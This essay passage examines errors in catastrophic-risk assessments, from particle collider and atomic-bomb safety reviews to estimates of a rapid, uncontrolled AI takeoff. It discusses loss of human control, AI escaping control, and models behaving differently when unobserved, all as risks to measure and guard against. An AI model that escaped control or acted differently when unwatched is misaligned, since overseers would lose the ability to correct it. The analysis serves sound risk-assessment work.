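Critics soon found errors. Dar and colleagues had concluded that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, pointed out to them that at the highest production rate their limit allowed, a run that long would be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet, so the chance of disaster would be about 63%. His paper *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) also described cases in which the limit itself would not hold. For example, strangelets that lasted for a second might destroy the Earth if RHIC made them,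 but those made in space would decay long before they reached a star.

The Brookhaven reviewers had made a similar mistake. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) recounts that their first version described limits as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They set each limit at the level of danger at which cosmic rays would, on average, have produced one destructive strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. The Moon would still have had a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of surviving at that level, so its survival is only weak evidence that the danger is lower. A limit with 95% confidence would have to be about three times as high. After Kent's criticisms, the reviewers removed the reassuring remarks, and their revised report relies ultimately on the theoretical arguments. Kent objects that they had originally made a different case to the public.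 As Kent understood it, the government had by then approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version.

### Survivors always observe survival

Nobody noticed a subtler flaw for another five years, while RHIC was running. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that nobody can infer from the Earth's long survival that planets rarely perish. Suppose vacuum decay destroyed a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape for billions of years by luck, and anyone alive to investigate would live in one of them. This is an *observation selection effect*. Observers find the same evidence of safety whether the danger is large or small, because nobody survives to collect evidence in the regions that were destroyed.

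The remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would have left observers alive. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. This works unless the destruction of one body would spread to the Earth. It fails for vacuum decay, because the light from a destroyed region would arrive at the same moment as the destruction.

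For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached them. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in about a billion years. Since natural collisions should trigger disasters at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would, they put the accelerator risk below one in a trillion per year.

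Kent objected to the repair in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He argued that if a catastrophe can strike a planet only after it forms, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting any given number of years, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence of how large the danger is. This objection is strong for black holes and strangelets but weaker for vacuum decay, which would stop new planets from forming as well as destroy existing ones. Vacuum decay was the case that Tegmark and Bostrom most needed to cover. Kent also noted that the factor of a thousand, taken from the Brookhaven review, falls to ten on that review's most cautious assumptions.

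### The layered argument about black holes

The next collider, CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, raised fears that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the case for safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once by *Hawking radiation*, a process that physicists widely accept but have never observed in a black hole. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

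Giddings and Mangano (2008) made a much better kind of argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They first give several independent reasons to expect that tiny black holes would evaporate, then suppose that all of these are wrong. Most black holes from particle collisions would start with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago. To be dangerous only when people make it, a black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating, although the two processes depend on similar physics.

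Giddings and Mangano then suppose that this happens anyway, and calculate how fast a stable, neutral black hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance below which extra dimensions of space would strengthen gravity. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, the Sun would die before the black hole grew enough to matter. If it is larger, growth could be faster, but cosmic rays would then have left the same black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth and would have been destroyed first. Astronomers observe such stars that are at least a billion years old. This rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, so the two calculations overlap. Wherever they were uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to safety. Using distant stars also avoids the selection effect that weakens any argument from the survival of the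 Earth or the Sun.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each part covers some cases where the previous ones fail, but they did not think the report settled the question. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit, and they saw no basis for assuming it was.

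Who checks the argument also matters. The official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), concluded that there was no danger. Mangano, one of the five reviewers, had co-written the main study they relied on. Johnson reports that John Ellis later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion" because the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter. A reviewer who is certain of the answer is less likely to find a mistake, though that doesn't make the review's conclusion wrong.

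### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a bomb could start a chain of fusion reactions in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that overstated the danger, such as that nitrogen nuclei fuse far more readily than they probably do. Even with these assumptions, the heated air would lose energy as radiation at least 1.6 times as fast as fusion supplied it, and no bomb could heat enough air to the temperature where the margin was that small.

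The popular version of the story includes a probability. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. By Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop if the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

Kent checked this against the Los Alamos analysis and found no probability in it, nor any result from which to derive one. In 2000 Kent also asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original work. Bethe replied through an intermediary that the conditions for ignition could not plausibly arise, and that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". Compton apparently never corrected Buck, and Kent infers that Compton probably did say it. The interview is therefore reasonable evidence of how much risk Compton thought acceptable, but not that anybody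 calculated the risk. Later versions have also changed the number. In 2025 dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, gave it as slightly less than one in 3 million, about a ninth of what Buck reported.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote chance that the air might burn in some way their model had missed, but they did not put a number on it. They called for further work because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. They were right that the atmosphere would not ignite, but the same laboratory later underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test by a factor of two to four. An error that large in the wrong direction would have erased their safety margin of 1.6, though heating enough air would still have been difficult.

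In 2025 Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a similar probability before they release extremely powerful systems. He and three students at MIT named it the *Compton constant*, the probability that such a system escapes human control. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Publishing a calculation lets outsiders look for mistakes in it, which nobody can do with Compton's three in a million.

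### Objections

One objection is that an unknown error could also mean the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general. For example, if Tegmark's argument for a 90% risk had a 20% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 10% if it were wrong, the overall estimate would fall to 74%. But when a reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher, so allowing for error nearly always raises the estimate.

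This reply shows which way to correct the estimate, but not by how much. P(X given not A) is roughly the probability that a well-informed person would give without the report's argument, and for some dangers that is already tiny. Jaffe and colleagues make a related point about RHIC, that a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument does not make strangelets any more likely. A disaster would still have to meet their four conditions. If each had a one in 100 chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four would be one in 100 million. Ord and colleagues ask for a substantive argument before anyone assumes that the risk is low if the safety argument is flawed. The need to meet all four conditions is such an argument, although it could also be mistaken. Ord and colleagues' case that the LHC had not met a reasonable standard is weaker than their case for using the formula.

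Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible way for the pencil to do it, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works less well for colliders, since people have described how a collider might destroy the Earth but not how leaving it switched off would. Even so, Kent concedes that the experiment has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. For AI, both sides can describe a danger, as those who would proceed point to disasters that advanced AI might prevent. The argument that waiting is safe can also be mistaken, so the formula applies to it too.

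Pascal's mugging is the general worry that tiny probabilities of huge losses could justify banning anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. That is true of many of the estimates in the surveys, but the argument doesn't work against someone who believes that the risk is one in a billion and that the surveys are worthless.

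The formula also applies to its authors' own paper, as they point out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million. The combined probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. An arithmetic mean suits this case because the doubt is about which of two methods is correct. In a small example of the same problem, Kent's work on errors in risk reports misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, and the mistake stood for twelve years until Johnson queried it.

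### A reported risk of 0.01%

Imagine that an AI company publishes a report putting the chance that its next model causes a catastrophe at 0.01%, or one in 10,000. An outside reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that if it is, the risk is 10%. The reader's estimate is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0051,

or about 0.5%. This is some fifty times the reported risk, and 98% of it comes from the error term. If the company refined its analysis and lowered its figure from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the reader's estimate would still be 0.5%. Halving the chance of an error would nearly halve it.

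The result depends on two numbers that the reader has to judge. With the report's 0.01% unchanged, the overall risk would be:

| Chance the argument is unsound | 1% risk if unsound | 10% risk if unsound | 50% risk if unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| 5% | 0.06% | 0.51% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 0.21% | 2.0% | 10% |

The reader's 5% is rightly higher than Ord and colleagues' guesses for physics, because the collider arguments used theories that physicists had tested for decades, while there is no accepted theory of how AI systems come to escape control. The 10% is close to the probability that Hinton and others give for AI catastrophe in general. Someone who thinks that today's methods cannot produce a dangerous system would choose a much lower figure, and would have good reason to worry less about errors in the report.

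### What a second argument adds

No report can eliminate the chance that it is wrong, but another argument can cover for it. Suppose a second team reaches the same 0.01% by a different route, and its argument also has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the two are fully independent, both fail only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The risk stays at 0.01% as long as either one holds, so the overall figure is

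0.9975 × 0.0001 + 0.0025 × 0.10 = 0.00035,

or about 0.035%. The second argument has cut the estimate to roughly a fifteenth of what it was, without anyone lowering the 0.01%.

Full independence is rare. Suppose both teams assume that the model behaves in use as it did in tests, and there is a 2% chance that this assumption is false and invalidates both arguments. Each argument still has a 5% chance of failing overall, but the chance that both fail is about 2.1% instead of 0.25%. The combined risk is 0.22%, more than six times as high as with independent arguments. A third team that made the same assumption could reduce the risk only to about 0.21%.

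Kent warned that the theoretical arguments and the cosmic-ray limits in the collider reports were not independent, because the limits relied on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets behave. Giddings and Mangano's calculation of how black holes grow came closer to independence. It relies mainly on how matter behaves at distances much larger than the black hole, where physicists have tested the laws thoroughly, so many mistakes about black hole evaporation would not affect it.

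Repeated checks by similar people add less assurance than they appear to. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. The mistake had also gone unnoticed in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. Kent recommends having a separate team look for a way the disaster could happen, as do Ord and colleagues, so that at least some of the experts gain by proving the argument wrong. Johnson points out that such a team may be hard to staff in particle physics, because about half the world's specialists use CERN. An AI company would have similar trouble staffing a team to attack its safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, if everyone who knows the system well enough works for the company.

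## What would show that a rapid, uncontrolled takeoff is unlikely

Anyone who calls a rapid, uncontrolled takeoff unlikely needs an argument too, and a good one identifies the step at which a takeoff would probably fail. The usual case for a takeoff has four premises:

1. AI systems come to do nearly all the work of AI research.
2. The returns to that research are high enough for progress to speed up.
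3. No shortage of anything else, such as chips for experiments, stops the acceleration early.
4. People lose control of the systems before they can respond.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even if AI does all the research, progress can slow down because new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. They disagree with the statistician I. J. Good, who thought in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. So the premises about returns and bottlenecks need evidence of their own, as does the premise about control.

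### Whether AI will do nearly all AI research

AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so much of what remains is judgement. Researchers use the term *research taste* for the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will automate coding and research taste, and how quickly superintelligence would follow. In December 2025 the group moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it expected a smaller speed-up from partial automation than it had before. If people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

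*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of research taste. Each of 20 models worked on eight open-ended problems like those in leading laboratories, designing experiments one after another and drawing conclusions from them. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model couldn't do well just by programming better. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded that standard with 2.3 times the experts' efficiency (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing power for experiments to reach the same score.

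That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But when Sherburn looked at the quality of the models' final results, performance doubled every 14.6 months, with no break in the trend. It isn't obvious which measure matters more for a takeoff. Efficiency matters if experiments are scarce, while the quality of the final result matters if progress depends on ideas that nobody has had. The human standard is also lower than it may sound, because it is the best of about three recruited experts on each problem, not the best researcher in the field.

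Sherburn gave the models their problems, and choosing a problem seems to be harder for them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Anthropic tested whether models preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers in 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 77% for another human researcher. A model with better judgement than people would also disagree with them, so this kind of test can detect poor judgement but not superhuman judgement.

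Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tested models on work closer to an ordinary job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models had met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but on research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss which findings mattered. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. That gap is a good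 reason not to infer too much about real work from benchmarks.

This is strong evidence that AI can't yet do nearly all AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about the next few years. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) extrapolates from the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. If both figures held for a year, the share left to people would shrink to about 8% of its original size. However, more than half of the growth in time horizons came from extra computing power, so the same progress would take longer with better software alone.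 The calculation also assumes that the work people still do differs from the rest only in taking longer, which doesn't seem true of identifying the key finding in a set of results.

To show that a rapid, uncontrolled takeoff is unlikely, a sceptic would need evidence that models' scores for choosing problems and completing whole projects had stayed flat over several generations while their other abilities kept improving, and nobody has that evidence yet.

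### Whether progress would speed up

If AI does come to do nearly all the research, whether progress then accelerates depends on the *returns parameter*, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power.

If the number of chips is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. But the next improvement usually takes more work. With r = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the one before, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort, so twice as many researchers need twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, the run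 continues like this:

| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1.07 | 6, 5.7, 5.5, 5.2, 5 | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1, 12 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 511 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 2, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 20.5 months if physical limits did not end the process.

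The speed of a takeoff depends on more than whether r is above 1, the question that gets most of the attention. An r of 1.07 counts as an explosion, yet its first five doublings are hardly quicker than at r = 1. The starting speed also matters. If handing research over to AI made it eight times faster at the outset, every time in the table would be an eighth as long. At r = 0.8, ten doublings would then take about a year and a half, even though progress slowed throughout. So showing that r is slightly below 1 would rule out runaway acceleration, but not a jump to far superhuman AI within a few years.

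Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's main estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, based on efficiency growing about 2.5 times a year and research staff growing about 2.4 times a year. Other central estimates Tadepalli lists range from 0.83, from the history of computer chess, to 1.89 for language models.

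Small changes in the figures used to calculate r can move it across 1. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5 times, for small models, to ten times, when every stage of training is included. If research effort triples each year, the lowest estimate gives an r of 0.37 and the highest gives 2.1. The result also depends on how research effort is measured. The number of AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year, and if that were the right measure, Tadepalli's efficiency figure would imply an r of only 0.77. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models of this kind.

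Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, did much to make r central to the debate in 2025. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden suppose that AI has fully automated AI research. They draw three quantities at random: the initial speed-up (between 2 and 32 times), whether progress accelerates after that (a 60% chance), and how far efficiency can rise before reaching its limits (between 6 and 16 factors of ten). In about 60% of cases, at least three years' worth of progress takes place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years' worth does. A critic on LessWrong complained that 40 pages of economic modelling obscured how crude the inputs were. That seems fair, but the results are still useful because they show that people who accept full automation can't reach a very low probability of such rapid progress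 without rejecting one of the three assumptions.

Tadepalli objects to another simplification in most models, which is treating research effort as a single quantity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a star of the field. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for an explosion. AI must become more efficient at the tasks it can already do, and it must take over new tasks quickly enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the work still left to humans limits progress, and if it only takes over new tasks, a fixed supply of computing power is divided among more and more of them. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 random draws of the inputs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws only reflect the spread of published estimates. The more robust result is that efficiency progress is what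 to measure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough to make progress self-sustaining. They estimate that gaining one point on Epoch's index of AI ability takes about 15% more software efficiency. Since they put the return to research at about 1, a one-point gain can sustain itself only if it makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual productivity gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. This is the best available evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration is under way, but it relies partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

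The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against high returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad points to computer chips, where the same rate of improvement takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. Large gains in computing power have also produced much smaller gains in performance at tasks such as chess and weather forecasting. Thorstad concludes that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have not offered strong enough evidence for it.

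The chip example doesn't establish that returns are low. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That implies an r of about 5, so returns were far above 1 even though ideas became much harder to find. Chips don't design themselves, so these returns did not lead to explosive growth. Thorstad's point about what the gains are worth is harder to answer, since r counts doublings of efficiency, not ability. Cunningham and colleagues assume something similar, with every tenfold gain in efficiency adding the same 15 points to the index. Nobody knows how many points separate a human-level researcher from a far superhuman one.

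### Whether something else would run short

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, large numbers of automated researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips. Otherwise, most of them will be waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and researchers, which measures how well one can replace the other. If it is above 1, an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. They used the spending of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, so the elasticity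 can be estimated from how far the companies shifted from people to chips.

Whitfill and Wu's first calculation gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace computing power. Their second measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the largest current models, and each such experiment needs more computing power as models grow. This time the elasticity was −0.10, indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. A takeoff would then require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances, which they consider fairly implausible. The same data therefore support either a takeoff with no more chips or almost no acceleration, depending on which calculation is right.

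Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every company's research computing was one-third of its training computing in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, because it drops out of the calculation, but if it changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

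TasteVal also bears on Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, in which the ceiling stays fixed only if AI is no better than people at learning about large models from small experiments. A researcher that gets the same result with less than half the computing power can in effect run more than twice as many experiments. That would raise the ceiling without removing it, and nobody has shown that the advantage holds at the size of the largest models.

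Chips are only one possible bottleneck. If AI can help improve only the steps that use half of a model's training compute, then cutting that half to nothing would just double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven help of this kind to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can work on the part holding it back. Good data may also run short, as may computing power for training models or running the AIs that do the research.

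These are reasonable grounds for doubting that an acceleration would become a full takeoff. They also mean that Tadepalli's 49% is on the high side as a real-world estimate, since that model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments. But a bottleneck that stopped progress only after a thousandfold gain might come too late to matter. Companies can also overcome some shortages by using revenue from better AI to buy more chips, though this takes longer than rewriting software.

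The evidence is weak, but an experiment could improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give randomly chosen teams more labour or more computing power and compare their progress, though no laboratory has published such a trial. The trial could use AI labour, which would be cheaper than human labour. If teams with ten times the AI labour and no extra chips barely progressed faster, the premise would look much less likely.

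### Whether people could respond in time

People could remain in charge even if a takeoff met all these conditions. Whether they would depends partly on how models behave when their inputs suggest that nobody is watching, which can be tested, and partly on how much warning people would get and what they could do with it.

Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that people would get a good deal of warning. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, he reasoned, people will build a series of AIs that are each slightly better at it than the last. They will put each of these to profitable use, so the economy should already be growing unusually fast by the time the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. This is a strong argument against a sudden jump in capability.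 It is also consistent with very fast change, and with Christiano's recent warnings about loss of control, because people may not use the chance to respond that gradual progress gives them.

The warning might also be harder to see than Christiano expected, because economic statistics might not show it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that raise economic output, and in their model the first can accelerate without the others. A company might also use its best systems mainly for its own research, so that most of the world wouldn't know how fast AI was improving.

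The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in 2008, doubts that any one project could get far ahead of the others. Most innovation consists of many small improvements by many organisations, which buy, copy and build on one another's work. If AI follows the same pattern, many advanced systems will exist under different owners, and none will be able to take over alone. But Hanson has also suggested that an economy run by machines could double in months or less, and at that pace a small lead could become a large one. In the r = 2 run above, a rival three months behind the leader starts half a doubling behind and is about 1.7 doublings behind by the end of the fifth doubling. Even if no system became dominant, people might not control any of them.

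*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates what an AI system can do from the power it has. It argues that power depends on permissions, money and institutions, and that people give systems access to these slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. New methods may appear in months, but organisations take years or decades to change how they work. During that time people can limit access, audit decisions and keep the means to shut systems off, as they do with other risky technologies. On this view, safety doesn't depend on getting a superintelligence's goals right at the first attempt.

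This describes hospitals and banks much better than AI companies, which use the AI they develop and want to move quickly both in developing it and in using it. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If a takeoff begins, it will begin in the part of the economy that adopts AI fastest.

A rapid, uncontrolled takeoff would become unlikely if someone showed, under realistic conditions, that an outside body could notice an acceleration and stop it in time, even if the acceleration were as fast as the evidence on returns allows. No one yet knows how much time that body would have or how much it would need.

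### Multiplying the premises

Suppose a sceptic gives each of the four premises a probability of 32%. Multiplied together, they come to 0.32⁴, or about 1%. Write A for automation, R for high returns, N for no early bottleneck and C for loss of control. The multiplication is right only if the four figures are those in

P(A) × P(R given A) × P(N given A and R) × P(C given A, R and N).

The sceptic has to assume that the earlier premises have come true before estimating the probability of the next. This usually raises the later estimates. If AI does nearly all AI research, it has presumably become good at choosing problems and designing efficient experiments, which makes an early shortage of experiments less likely. If research has then accelerated with nothing to stop it, people have less time to respond. A sceptic who took this into account might arrive at 32%, 45%, 55% and 65%, which multiply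 to about 5%.

The dependence can also be slight. In Tadepalli's draws, the condition on efficiency held 56% of the time and the condition on new tasks 85%. Both held in 49% of draws, compared with the 48% expected if they were independent. But Tadepalli drew the six inputs separately. A fact that affected several of them at once, such as AI research being easier than anyone thought, would make the premises much more dependent on each other.

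The product also covers only one route to a takeoff. Others might be a loop in which AI earns the money to buy ever more chips, an acceleration that begins while people still do a fifth of the research, or a single discovery that changes what existing chips can do. If these other routes had a combined chance of 2%, they would contribute more to the total than the original 1%. The risk of gradually losing control without a takeoff would be additional.

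Yudkowsky named the general mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone breaks an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them, and treats the tiny product as a finding. In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At about 50% each, his chance was roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination, and although one such result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, the method was clearly flawed, because a candidate who survives the first three stages has shown that the pundits misjudged something, and will probably find the next three easier than they expected.

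People also hesitate to give any stage 97%, even when that figure is right. A premise split into ten steps at 90% each falls to 35%, so an analyst who keeps splitting can make nearly anything look improbable. One check is to apply the same method to the opposite conclusion. A sceptic who used it to put a takeoff at 1% might list four things that must go right for people to stay in control, give each 60%, and get 13%. The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to only 14%, so at least one of them is far too low.

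The opposite error is to forget to multiply the probabilities. Four steps at 70% each have only a 24% chance of all happening, even when each figure already takes the earlier steps into account, yet a story made of such steps can seem plausible as a whole. Someone can therefore consider every premise of the takeoff argument likely and still have good reason to think the conclusion unlikely, unless other routes to it make up the difference. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI splits up its question without making either error so plainly. It assigns probabilities to six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and arrives at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith later raised this to more than 10%, which suggests that even careful estimates of this kind can change a lot.

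### Who has to prove what

Many people find a rapid takeoff so strange that they think its supporters should have to prove it. Karnofsky tries to quantify this reaction in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He argues that AI able to automate scientific progress will probably arrive this century, and that this may make it the most important century in history. If humanity has between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a century picked at random has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important. But the present century differs from a random one because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and computers are less than a century old. Even after allowing for some of this, Karnofsky finds a gap of about a hundredfold between the starting probability and the 15% to 30% he would defend, so his claim still needs proof.

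Another way to set a starting estimate is to consider only how long people have been trying to build human-level AI. After n failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts at m / (n + m + 1). If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, 70 failures give a 10/81, or 12%, chance of success in the next ten years. Karnofsky cites a more careful 2021 report along these lines, which gave an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Seventy years without success are weak evidence against success in the next ten, particularly since most of the spending and computing is recent.

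Karnofsky also considers whether past hype should make people discount present forecasts. Expectations were probably too high between 1956 and 1973, but after that few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, so there is no long run of failed predictions. Steady economic growth over the last 200 years is a better reason for doubt. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and extending that trend would bring explosive growth by about the middle of this century.

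None of this makes a takeoff likely. These starting points are about whether AI will be able to do the research, and they are high enough that a sceptic can't put that premise below 1% by arguing that it sounds strange. Thorstad has a better case for placing the burden of proof on the other side when the question is whether the research would then keep accelerating itself, because hardly any technology has done that for long. It is fair for each side to bear the burden on the premise where its view departs from the historical record.

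Only the companies know how much computing power they use, what they use it for and how much of their research is done by AI. Outsiders are estimating r from staff counts and published prices. If a company says that the chance of an uncontrolled takeoff is below 1%, it is reasonable to ask the company for its figures.

### What a well-founded "below 1%" would contain

One premise could be enough if someone showed that it had less than a 1% chance of being true and that no other route got around it. None of the evidence on the four premises comes close to that, so for now a low estimate has to combine several moderate doubts, and would need:

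- A definite event, a date and the conditions assumed. "A takeoff is unlikely" could mean by 2030 or ever, and with or without government intervention.
- A probability for each premise that takes the earlier ones as true, together with an estimate for the other routes to a takeoff, including some allowance for routes nobody has thought of.
- Measurements of returns from inside several laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data at all on how much the companies spend on running AI for their own research. The plausible range for r would have to lie far enough below 1 that progress would fade within a few doublings, even after a large initial speed-up.
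- Controlled experiments on whether more AI labour speeds up research when the supply of chips is fixed. Past spending can't settle this, as Whitfill and Wu's two answers show.
- Results from whole research projects, including the choice of problem, repeated on several generations of models. A low score for one generation would not be enough if the scores were rising.
- A tested way to stop. It should specify who would notice an acceleration, from what signal, and how long a halt would take, and it should still work if the estimates of returns and bottlenecks turn out to be wrong.
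- Room for argument error, since a 5% chance of an unsound argument, with a 20% risk if it is unsound, would use up the entire 1%.
- An expiry date, and results that would cancel the estimate sooner. One would be evidence that a one-point gain in AI ability now makes research 15% more productive, when the last estimate was 9% and rising.

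## What testing and a record without catastrophe can show

When a company calls its model low-risk, the evidence is usually that the model has passed its tests and that nothing disastrous has happened since people began using it. How reassuring this is depends on how many real chances the model has had to fail.

### The rule of three

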